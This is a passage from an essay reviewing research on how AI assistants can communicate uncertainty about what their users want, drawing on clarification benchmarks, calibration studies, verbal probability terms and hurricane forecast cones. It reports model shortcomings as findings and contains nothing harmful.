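On ALFWorld-Clarification the method improves on the two baselines by 73% and 36%, but the last column shows why those percentages overstate how well it works. An agent that asked about every task would have perfect recall and 50% precision, which already gives an F1 of 0.67. The method does distinguish the two kinds of request on ALFWorld-Clarification, where it classifies 68% of tasks correctly, compared with 50% for always asking. On WebShop-Clarification it classifies 49% correctly, which is no better than chance, although GLM-4.7 reached 72%.

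The request-uncertainty figure means different things for different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek's F1 on ALFWorld-Clarification rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07. An overseer who had learned to intervene at 0.6 with one model would have to relearn when to intervene after an upgrade.

Agents also completed fewer tasks when they reported the extra figure. Average task success across benchmarks and models was 28.6% with ReAct+UE, 27.8% with Uncertainty-Aware Memory and 27.0% with the new method. For GPT-5.1 on REAL, a set of simulated websites, success fell from 32.1% with ReAct+UE to 19.2% with the new method. In tasks that only the new method failed, Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action.

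Matsnev also acknowledges that the gaps in the requests are artificial, and recommends training models to separate the two kinds of doubt instead of relying on prompts. For the drafts, an overseer could infer from a request uncertainty of 0.7 that something is missing from the instruction, but not the probability of deletion. The overseer would have to look for the alternatives in the written explanation, which the benchmarks do not score.

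### How well stated confidence matches results

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with *expected calibration error*. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = Σ (n_b / N) · | share correct in group b − average confidence in group b |

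Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence on 100 requests and gets 70 right, then reports 60% on another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is 0.125. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's action confidence had errors between 0.24 and 0.66, and in every case the model was overconfident.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B with their token probabilities on 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. After answering, each model was given its answer again and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence had a calibration error between 0.16 and 0.27. Token probabilities, which the researchers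 had first recalibrated on 1,000 other questions, had an error between 0.03 and 0.11.

Most of that difference comes from the recalibration. Before recalibration, the token probabilities had errors of 0.24 to 0.39, worse than the statements in three of the four models and about level in the fourth. When Kumaran and colleagues recalibrated the statements as well, their error fell to about 0.03 or less. But recalibration only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale, so it cannot improve how confidence ranks the answers. The statements were clearly worse at ranking, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities.

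More recent models do better. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. When the models stated their confidence along with the answer, their calibration errors were about 0.03 and 0.05, and their AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine mistakes. The wording of the prompt still mattered. When the researchers used equivalent wordings to ask for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of them.

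Training can also improve calibration. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, cut a model's calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049 without making its answers less accurate. During training, the model received a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p was its stated confidence. If its chance of being correct is q, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when it states a confidence of q.

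All of these repairs depend on having known correct answers. Kumaran and colleagues had a thousand questions with known answers to recalibrate on, and Guo and colleagues could score every reply. A developer who wanted to do the same for a principal's wishes would have to use what other people wanted, or what the same principal wanted earlier, and these may not fit the present request. Success on trivia is also weak evidence that a model will succeed here, because a model that can judge the limits of its own knowledge may still misjudge another person's intentions.

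### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant could be useful without a calibrated number if it reliably noticed when a request left something important open. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW*, a Scale AI benchmark of long tasks in office work, coding and software tool use. They removed details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see which omissions mattered. A task was "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if the attempts ended differently, and "benign" if the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. The labels on the final 285 tasks therefore depend on what happens when agents try them, not on someone's opinion of the wording.

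On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task at least once in three attempts. It solved 47% when details were missing and 78% when it could also question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts on these tasks, including many where it could have succeeded without asking, and gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are no longer the newest, but their differences suggest that how often an assistant asks depends heavily on its general habits and only partly on the request.

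The agents often handled vague wording worse than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a specific reference with a phrase like "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption, whereas a complete omission could leave a noticeable gap. Phrases such as "the old drafts" are common in ordinary requests, so tests that only delete words may make detection look easier than it is. LHAW also leaves out requests with several valid readings, like the one about the shared folder. An assistant can misread such a request and finish the job without seeing an error.

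Smaller models can ask for clarification more often when a question is clear than when it is ambiguous. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) let a model with 7 billion parameters decide when to ask for clarification of questions about financial tables. It asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. After training on examples labelled as clear or ambiguous, it asked on 26% of the clear questions and 87% of the ambiguous ones.

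The scoring rules of these benchmarks can hide doubt that the assistant registered. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts a clarification only when the agent asks the user, so private reasoning about an ambiguity scores the same as not noticing it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) has a separate category for agents that state an assumption and carry on. An assistant that notices an ambiguity but doesn't mention it needs different training from one that never notices it.

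### Predicting one person's preferences

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much individual users' tastes differ from the average, using their choices between pairs of replies. Tastes for links, emoji and tables varied so much that many users had the opposite preference from the average user. Individual choices were also noisy. Other things being equal, a user with average tastes chose a reply with a perfect accuracy score over one scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of what someone likes, and even an assistant that knew a user's tastes exactly would often be unsure which reply they would pick.

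Models do not always detect when they lack the evidence to decide. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the stated preferences did not settle a question, models silently relied on predictable assumptions, for example by completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Adding an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some settings but not others.

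*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* provides the most direct evidence on whether models can tell when they don't know what a user wants. In one of its examples, a user who has said she prefers savoury food mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries, which puts her old preference in doubt. When human judges compared replies in situations like this, they mostly preferred the assistant to ask, check whether the preference still held, or offer options without committing to one. Only 8.5% of their choices were replies that simply acted on the old preference.

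Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, then faced such conversations with simulated users. They picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when choosing from four, two of which were suitable, but only 37% of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable, and 59% mainly acted on the old preference. The 82% and 37% are not strictly comparable, since random choice would score 50% on the first task. But when the researchers told the models which approach to take, the models followed it on 95% of turns, so they had trouble choosing the approach rather than writing the reply.

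The researchers also found that the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, carried information about whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised. Kumaran and colleagues had shown that such signals can affect behaviour on factual questions. By strengthening or weakening the activation pattern linked to confidence, they varied the share of questions that Gemma declined to answer from 7% to 66.5%. The information about preferences, however, had little influence on what the models wrote. A developer with access to the activations might therefore detect doubt that the principal would not see in the reply. The activations would show only that the old preference is in doubt, so the assistant would still have to find out what the principal wants now.

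## Words such as "probably" and "you might want"

Suppose an assistant estimates a 0.7 chance that its principal wants the old drafts deleted. The easiest way to convey this is with a *verbal probability term*, a word or phrase that stands for a likelihood, such as "probably". These terms fit naturally into a chat and don't imply more precision than the assistant has. Psychologists have studied them for decades, mostly in statements about weather, illness and politics, and have found that readers disagree widely about what they mean but tend to assume everyone else reads them the same way they do.

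### One word, many numbers

In March 1951, an official US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

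Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to prevent this. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades between certainty and impossibility:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
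| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility". An assistant could likewise use "possible" for a goal that it can imagine its principal having but has no basis for judging how likely it is.

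On this scale the principal "probably" wants the drafts deleted, which is accurate enough, but the scale is too coarse at the top. With the payoffs used earlier, deleting the drafts beats archiving them only above a probability of about 0.93, the middle of the range for "almost certain". An overseer who reads "the customer almost certainly wants these deleted" cannot tell whether the probability is 0.99, which would justify deletion, or 0.87, which would not.

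Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scale gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended odds however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent conceded this and gave up on printing the scale in every estimate. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* partly supports each side, since it found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

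Psychologists later measured these meanings more carefully. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes experiments in which people see two wheels of chance with different shares coloured in, and say which one better fits a word such as "likely" and by how much. From many such comparisons, researchers draw a curve, called a membership function, that shows how well the word fits each probability from 0 to 1. Even one person's curve is usually wide. When researchers asked for the lowest and highest probability a term could mean, the typical range was about 0.1 wide for "almost certain" and more than 0.5 wide for "possible". People also choose different words. When 20 people were asked to describe 11 wheels in their own terms, they came up with 111 phrases.

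Readers also tend to assign a word a probability closer to 0.5 than the writer intended. So an assistant that writes "almost certainly" may seem less sure than it is, and "very unlikely" may alarm readers more than it should.

### What the reader already expects

When Wallsten and Budescu wrote, US National Weather Service forecasters could use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30% to 50%, and "likely" only for 60% or 70%. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) asked professional forecasters to interpret such words in medical statements. On average, the forecasters took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained to mean 39%, but a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. Sprains are common, and severe reactions to flu shots are rare. In a second experiment, students' interpretations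 looked like an average of the word's usual meaning and the event's *base rate*, which is how often such events happen in general. Their interpretations of low-probability terms such as "rarely" shifted much less than those of neutral or high-probability terms.

The base rate for a wish is how often the reader thinks people want such a thing. Suppose an engineer at the vendor takes "probably" to mean about 0.7 and believes that 95% of customers who ask for a clear-out want deletion. If the engineer weights the two equally, they will read the message as meaning 0.825. But the assistant may already have used other customers' habits to arrive at 0.7, in which case the engineer has counted the same evidence twice. This problem doesn't arise for a principal who knows what she wants.

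### Printing the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a scale much like Kent's. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the scale. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the report's writers had meant, and the lowest and highest they might have meant. One group had no guidance, and another could open the official scale with a click. A third group saw the official numerical range beside every term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

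When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the official range. A quarter of readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the range to 41%. Letting readers look up the scale helped much less. Their ranges fitted it fully 14% of the time, compared with 6% for readers without any guidance. A glossary in an assistant's settings menu is therefore unlikely to help much.

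Readers paid attention to the width of the printed range. For "very likely", the range they considered possible was typically 0.23 wide with the official numbers and 0.11 wide with the narrower ones. With printed numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which was still well above the official limit of 10%. The test sentences may partly explain this, because the researchers had created some of the negative statements by reversing positive ones, so readers had to untangle double negatives.

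The pattern also appears outside the United States. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) sampled people in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, 27% of about 10,000 people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as the panel intended. When people also saw the numbers, the share rose to 40%, which still left most of them misinterpreting the terms.

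Budescu (2016) later proposed to the IPCC that each term have a default range that writers could narrow when the evidence allowed. "Likely" might mean 60% to 85% by default, and a writer with better evidence could write "likely (65%–75%)". An assistant could do the same, using "probably (50–85%)" after one ambiguous sentence and "probably (65–75%)" after months of working with the same person.

Giving a probability doesn't fix a vague description of the wish. Budescu, Broomell and Por point out that readers may disagree about a forecast of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents because they differ on what counts as large and abrupt. Wallsten and Budescu make the same point about a 70% chance that noon will be "warm". Wishes are often vague too. If an assistant tells a principal that there is a 70% chance she wants a warmer cover letter, she may accept the figure and still picture a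 different letter from the one the assistant would write. "Deleted" and "archived" cause less trouble because it is usually clear whether they apply to a file.

### Which way a phrase points

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but draw a reader's attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a chance that the customer wants these deleted" draws attention to deletion, while "it is not certain that the customer wants these deleted" draws attention to the alternative. Psychologists, notably Teigen and Brun, call this property *directionality*. One way to detect it is to check which reasons fit naturally after a phrase. In an example from Juanchich, a horse called Blacky may possibly win the race "because he is in excellent shape". After "it is not certain that Blacky will win", a reason such as an injury would fit more naturally.

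Whether a phrase is positive or negative affects decisions. People will recommend a medical treatment that has "some possibility" of success, but not one whose success is "quite uncertain", even when they judge that both phrases describe the same chance of a cure. *The rational side of decision “bias” based on verbal probabilities*, by Gu, Honda and colleagues, summarises earlier studies in which people took more risks after reading positive phrases, and argues that this response may be rational. It would be sensible, for instance, if speakers tended to choose positive phrases when they had reasons to expect the outcome. Whether the same holds for an AI assistant depends on whether it chooses phrases based on its evidence or out of habits from training.

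Direction also matters when an overseer receives several messages. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) found that two positive phrases reinforce each other, raising people's combined estimate even if both describe low probabilities. Two negative phrases lower the estimate, whatever probabilities they describe. The reinforcing effect was weaker for numbers. If two agents each report "a chance" that the customer wants the drafts deleted, the engineer may become more confident than either agent, even though both agents have only read the same sentence from the customer.

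### When "might" is good manners

"You might want to archive these" is ordinarily gentle advice, whereas the "might" in "It might rain" expresses doubt. A principal who reads the first sentence will probably conclude that the assistant understood her request and recommends archiving, even if the assistant doesn't know what she asked for. "You may prefer to keep a copy" and "perhaps you'd like these archived" can mislead her in the same way.

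Research on politeness helps explain why. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, describes findings by Juanchich and Sirota (2015) that speakers are more likely to hedge when they address someone of higher status and when the subject is serious, such as a poor financial decision. Listeners allow for this. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) found that people thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that listeners suspect a tactful speaker of softening bad news. Severity does not always have this effect, though. Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients interpreted such phrases similarly whether the possible side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

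When an assistant writes to its principal about deleting her files, she has reason to read a hedge as tact, both because the assistant is her subordinate and because the matter is serious. If it warns that she "might lose something important", she may take the warning more seriously than the words suggest, which is a fairly safe mistake. But if it writes "I think you may want these deleted", she may read "I think" and "may" as courtesies and miss the doubt. This is an inference, since neither experiment involved a speaker who was unsure about the listener's own wishes.

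The same research suggests how a principal would interpret different messages about the shared folder. In each case below, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the principal wanting deletion.

| Message | What a reader is likely to believe |
|---|---|
| "You might want to archive the old drafts." | The assistant recommends archiving. Nothing suggests that it thinks deletion is more likely to be what she wants. |
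| "You probably want the old drafts deleted." | The assistant has understood and is about to delete them. "Probably" could mean almost anything above one half, or could simply be polite. |
| "It's not certain that you want the old drafts deleted." | The assistant has doubts about deletion and may be leaning against it. |
| "I can't tell whether you want the old drafts deleted or archived. Deletion seems more likely (about 70%), but I couldn't undo it." | The assistant has not fully understood the request, is leaning towards deletion, and could do permanent damage. |

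The last message is the longest, but only it makes clear that the doubt is the assistant's. "I can't tell" refers to the assistant's understanding, whereas "it's not certain that you want" could suggest that the principal hasn't made up her mind. Ulmer and colleagues cite a related experiment by Løhre and Teigen (2016), in which people found statements like "it is 60% certain" more trustworthy, but statements like "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging. The first-person form is also more accurate when the statement is about what the principal wants, since she may be entirely certain of that herself.

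Someone other than the principal mostly won't take such wording as a polite suggestion. An engineer at the vendor who sees "the customer might want these archived" isn't being advised to archive anything, and so reads it as a report of doubt. A developer who tests such wordings only on third-party overseers could therefore miss the problem that principals will have.

### How people read a language model's hedges

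Experiments with language models mostly concern factual answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies, including one by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people relied on an AI more when it appeared more confident. Reliable expressions of doubt could make people's own answers more accurate. However, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people struggle to recognise a model's wrong answers, and later researchers cite that work as a warning that readers may overestimate the confidence of a model that hedges.

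Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether a hedge has the same effect in different languages. They recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Participants relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese, although the same people made both sets of choices.

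A likely reason is that Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also used mostly weak expressions in Japanese, but this did not make its Japanese users safer. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on confident replies by the share of those replies that were wrong, and got 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. They also note that people rely even more on replies without any expression of confidence, which is worrying for a message like "I'll delete the old drafts now".

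*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares a model's internal confidence, the confidence it states and the confidence readers perceive. Native speakers of seven languages read hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini, with up to ten usable raters per language. For each answer, they gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to being right. The average range was 0.23 wide in English and 0.29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence than others in the weakest phrases, while Japanese speakers perceived less in the strongest ones.

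In the Japanese results, Terranova and colleagues' raters perceived less confidence in strong phrases, while Rathi and colleagues' participants relied on such phrases more. The people and the phrases were different, so the contrast may not mean much, but it suggests that noticing doubt and acting on it are separate steps. An overseer might correctly rate "I think you want these deleted" as hesitant and still let the deletion go ahead.

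Terranova and colleagues then used the raters' judgements to convert models' hedges into probabilities, and compared these with how often the models' answers were right. They tested 23 versions of fairly small models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated and the models' stated percentages were the worst, with hedges in between. Tao and colleagues' results for the larger GPT-5 mini are less clear. When they told the model to hedge if it was unsure, its words were better calibrated than its percentages on two sets of questions but worse on the third and hardest. On all three sets, the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the words did. Neither study gives a general reason to prefer words.

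Both comparisons also depend on average readings, which hide how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences but kept only 12,762, mainly by discarding those too far from the average. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, and some probably came from people who understood the words differently. A hedge that is well calibrated for the average reader can still mislead the person who has to decide about the drafts.

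The assistant's role can also change its wording. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, casting them in different relationships, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In strict hierarchies, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only one of these or neither. How well their expressed uncertainty matched their accuracy also varied sharply between relationships. A principal may therefore sometimes be right to dismiss an assistant's hedges as deference, though the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

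### Human-like hedging or a fixed scale

Ulmer and colleagues want language models to express doubt more the way people do. They argue that people can seldom calculate a precise probability, so a vague word honestly conveys a vague estimate. A percentage can look more authoritative than it is, especially when a model has no reliable way to compute it, and readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misunderstand it. Hedging can also preserve trust, because speakers who sound confident lose credibility when they are wrong.

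People hedge to express doubt, but also to be tactful, to reflect status or to make a recommendation. Listeners who know the speaker can often tell these apart. This is harder for an overseer who doesn't know why a model chose "might", and in messages about what a principal wants, the polite meaning is often the more natural one.

Readers also tend to prefer numbers. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. Those who preferred words mostly found them easier and more natural, while those who preferred numbers thought them more precise. Ease of expression matters little for an assistant, so its developer can go by what readers prefer.

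The best evidence against relying on a fixed scale of words comes from weather forecasters, who used an official definition of "chance" at work but abandoned it when the subject was medicine. Wallsten and Budescu concluded from this that meanings "cannot be legislated". The experiment didn't test whether the scale fails for rain. But an assistant may deal with files in the morning and a medical appointment in the afternoon, so its principal would have to keep one scale in mind across many subjects.

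Ulmer and colleagues want each model to use similar expressions for similarly likely events, which was also Kent's aim. They differ on whether the wording should adapt to the reader. Adaptation could help a principal who has used the same assistant for a year, because she can learn what its "probably" means and correct her understanding when it is wrong. An engineer who oversees agents for hundreds of customers needs "probably" to mean the same thing in every message, and would benefit most from a number beside it.

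## Drawn boundaries, sample outcomes and lists of possible goals

A message such as "you probably want these deleted" expresses uncertainty about a single goal. An assistant could instead show several possibilities by drawing a boundary around the likely ones, giving examples of how things might turn out, or listing the goals its principal may have. Research on hurricane maps suggests that many readers will assume anything the display omits has been ruled out.

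### How forecasters draw the cone

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center draw the cone of uncertainty by predicting where a storm's centre will be at set times over the next five days. They place a circle around each predicted position, just large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area these circles sweep out along the track. The Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) gives the radii of the Atlantic circles as 39 nautical miles one day ahead, 95 three days ahead and 200 five days ahead.

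The cone widens only because forecasts get less accurate with time. All Atlantic storms in a season get the same circles, whether they move steadily or erratically. At any of the set times, the centre has about a one-in-three chance of being outside its circle. The cone also covers only the centre, not the storm's size, strength or flooding, so a town outside the cone can be badly damaged even if the storm follows the forecast exactly.

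### The edge as a limit of danger

*Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs what happened before Hurricane Charley struck in August 2004. The standard forecast graphic then had a thin black line down the middle of the cone, marking the most likely track. For more than a day the line ran to Tampa Bay. Less than two hours before landfall it shifted south, and the storm hit Punta Gorda, about 70 miles from Tampa, with winds of 145 miles per hour. The Punta Gorda area had been inside the cone for four days.

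In a government survey afterwards, 53% of people in the most exposed zones around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar zones on the southwest coast, where Charley came ashore. About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if the storm had seemed to be heading straight for them. Broad and colleagues do not claim that the graphic caused this difference, since official orders, housing and past experience also affect who leaves. But the pattern fits their other evidence that people focused on the line and overlooked the cone around it. Removing the line may not be enough, because when the weather service invited comments on a version with only dots, one person reported mentally connecting them.

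Other readers notice the cone but misunderstand its edge. Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online in 2019 for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*. Of those surveyed, 48% thought the cone showed that no damage was predicted outside it, 48% thought it contained every possible path of the storm's centre, and 44% thought it showed the storm's forecast size.

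Some of these wrong answers may have been guesses, since the questions were true-or-false and someone guessing would get about half of them wrong. Some respondents may also have answered carelessly or misunderstood the scale, since more of them were "most worried" by the symbol for a tropical depression than by the symbol for a major hurricane. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly, though guessing alone would have produced about 6%. The survey is good evidence that many Floridians did not know what the cone's edge meant, but weaker evidence that they firmly believed it marked the limit of danger.

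Experiments on decisions provide better evidence. In *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues had 20 students in Florida and 22 in Colorado decide repeatedly whether to evacuate a town. The researchers told the students that the cone did not show the storm's size and that hazardous conditions could occur outside it. Even so, right at the edge of the cone, the Florida students switched from evacuating to staying, whether the cone was narrow or wide. They evacuated 78% of the towns inside it and 21% of those outside. The Colorado students, who had little experience of hurricanes, continued to evacuate towns somewhat further out.

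Familiarity with a display may therefore not correct a misreading, though it can help people understand an unfamiliar symbol. Witt and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the Florida students more reluctant to evacuate. That could explain why the students evacuated fewer towns, but not why their decisions shifted with the cone's edge when its width changed.

Blurring or shading the cone's edge has not solved the problem either. In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues had 43 students estimate a storm's path from the standard cone, a blurred one and one with graded shading. The students' estimates differed from those of three experienced meteorologists by an average of 41 points for the standard cone, 46 for the blurred cone and 43 for the graded one. The blurred cone was significantly worse than the standard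 one, perhaps because its shading was too faint. In interviews, some students took a fuzzy edge to mean the warning was less urgent.

### The widening cone as a growing storm

Readers also mistake the width of the cone for the size of the storm. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr) describes an experiment by Ruginski and colleagues (2016) in which people rated the damage a storm would do to an oil rig. People who saw any of three versions of the cone expected more damage at later points along its centre, where the cone is wider, while those who saw a set of separate possible tracks expected less damage at later points.

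Padilla and colleagues asked about size and wind speed separately, because "damage" could mean a bigger storm or a stronger one. Students who saw the cone gave higher ratings for both at the storm's centre than students who saw separate tracks. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group said the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of the track group. The cone's widening means only that forecasters become less certain over time, but just 39% of the cone group said the display showed this, compared with 53% of the track group.

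Padilla and colleagues say people make this error because distance on a map normally stands for distance on the ground, so a wider shape looks like a wider storm. They expect a boundary to work better where nobody could mistake it for a physical one. If they are right, a list of goals is unlikely to cause this error, because it has no width. The belief that anything outside the boundary is safe depends less on the map, because people can make the same assumption about anything left off a list.

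### Sample tracks instead of a shape

An *ensemble display* shows many possible outcomes, such as individual storm tracks, and leaves readers to judge the overall pattern. It has no outer boundary, and the storm is more likely to pass where the tracks are close together. But readers can give too much weight to a single track.

Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students a set of tracks and two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart, and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the middle of the forecast. Students wrongly chose the outer rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track crossed the inner rig, and in 304 of 688 when a track crossed the outer one. In the researchers' statistical model, the probability of choosing the inner rig fell from 99.7% to 64%. The effect recurred in a third experiment, in which students could also answer that the damage would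 be equal. The drawn tracks are only a sample, and another sample from the same forecast might have missed the outer rig.

Moving displays might avoid this, since they leave no line on the map. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues showed 40 students either a cone or 18 small squares that moved quickly across the screen along different possible paths. With the cone, evacuation dropped sharply just beyond the edge, although students had been told that the cone contained only 67% of the predicted paths. The decline was much more gradual with the moving squares.

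For towns in the middle of the forecast, however, students ordered an evacuation only 72% of the time with the squares, compared with 94% with the cone. The gap was largest when the paths were most spread out, which is partly reasonable because any one town is then less likely to be hit. But ordering fewer evacuations would leave some people in the most likely path at home. Witt and colleagues suggest using moving displays early, to get a wide area preparing, and switching to a cone as the storm approaches.

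An assistant that previewed ten different outcomes might have the same effect on an overseer. The variety could make the deletion of the drafts feel less urgent, even if seven of the ten previews showed it.

### What the Hurricane Center changed in 2026

The Center changed its standard cone graphic for the 2026 season. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026), the graphic now marks storm watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast. The Center also replaced the dotted area for days four and five with plain white. In Evans and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents thought the dotted area showed the storm at its largest, so removing it eliminates one source of error.

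Coloured warnings outside the cone show readers that places outside it aren't always safe. In a University of Miami article by Jones (2024), the cyclone researcher Brian McNoldy welcomes an earlier trial version for this reason. But forecasters normally issue watches about 48 hours before dangerous conditions arrive and warnings about 36 hours before, so when a storm is four days away, the map may show only the cone. The new colours show where officials expect danger, but they don't explain what the cone means.

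The Center also tested a second cone, made from ellipses instead of circles, alongside the standard one and took public comments on it until November 30, 2026. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) explains that a storm can arrive earlier or later than forecast, or drift to the left or right of the forecast track. Unlike a circle, an ellipse can show a different amount of error in each of these directions. The Center based the length and width of each ellipse on the 90th percentile of the two kinds of error over the previous five years, and expects the storm's centre to fall inside each one 90% of the time.

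If that figure holds, someone who relies on the edge will be wrong about the centre's position one time in ten instead of one in three. Whether it holds depends on how the Center combines the two errors. If each axis held 90% of one kind of error, and the errors were independent and followed bell curves, the ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time. The experimental cone also still has a firm edge, widens with time and covers only the storm's centre, which are the features behind both misreadings. A higher percentage might even make people more confident that they are safe outside it.

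### Drawing a boundary around a wish

When the principal asks the assistant to clear out "the old drafts", the assistant doesn't know how old a draft must be to count, but it can draw that uncertainty as a range. Suppose it thinks she most likely means drafts more than 12 months old, and gives a two-thirds chance that her cut-off is between 6 and 18 months. It could shade the drafts between those ages and label them "may be affected".

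A five-month-old draft would be unshaded but could still be at risk. If the remaining third of the probability is split evenly between shorter and longer cut-offs, there is a one-in-six chance that the principal means something under six months. A colleague who saw that the draft was unshaded might conclude that it was safe. If the assistant also marked 12 months as its best guess, a colleague with a ten-month-old draft might make the mistake that people in Punta Gorda may have made with the black line.

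The assistant can list deletion and archiving as possible goals, though it cannot shade a range between them as on a map, and the end of the list then serves as the boundary. "You may want these deleted or archived" does not literally exclude other goals, just as a hurricane forecast cone does not exclude other tracks. Applying the hurricane results to such a list is still an inference, and it is more likely to hold for the engineer at the vendor than for the principal.

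### Lists with a stated chance of being right

A list can come with a guarantee. A *prediction set* is a list of candidate answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability, known as its coverage:

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

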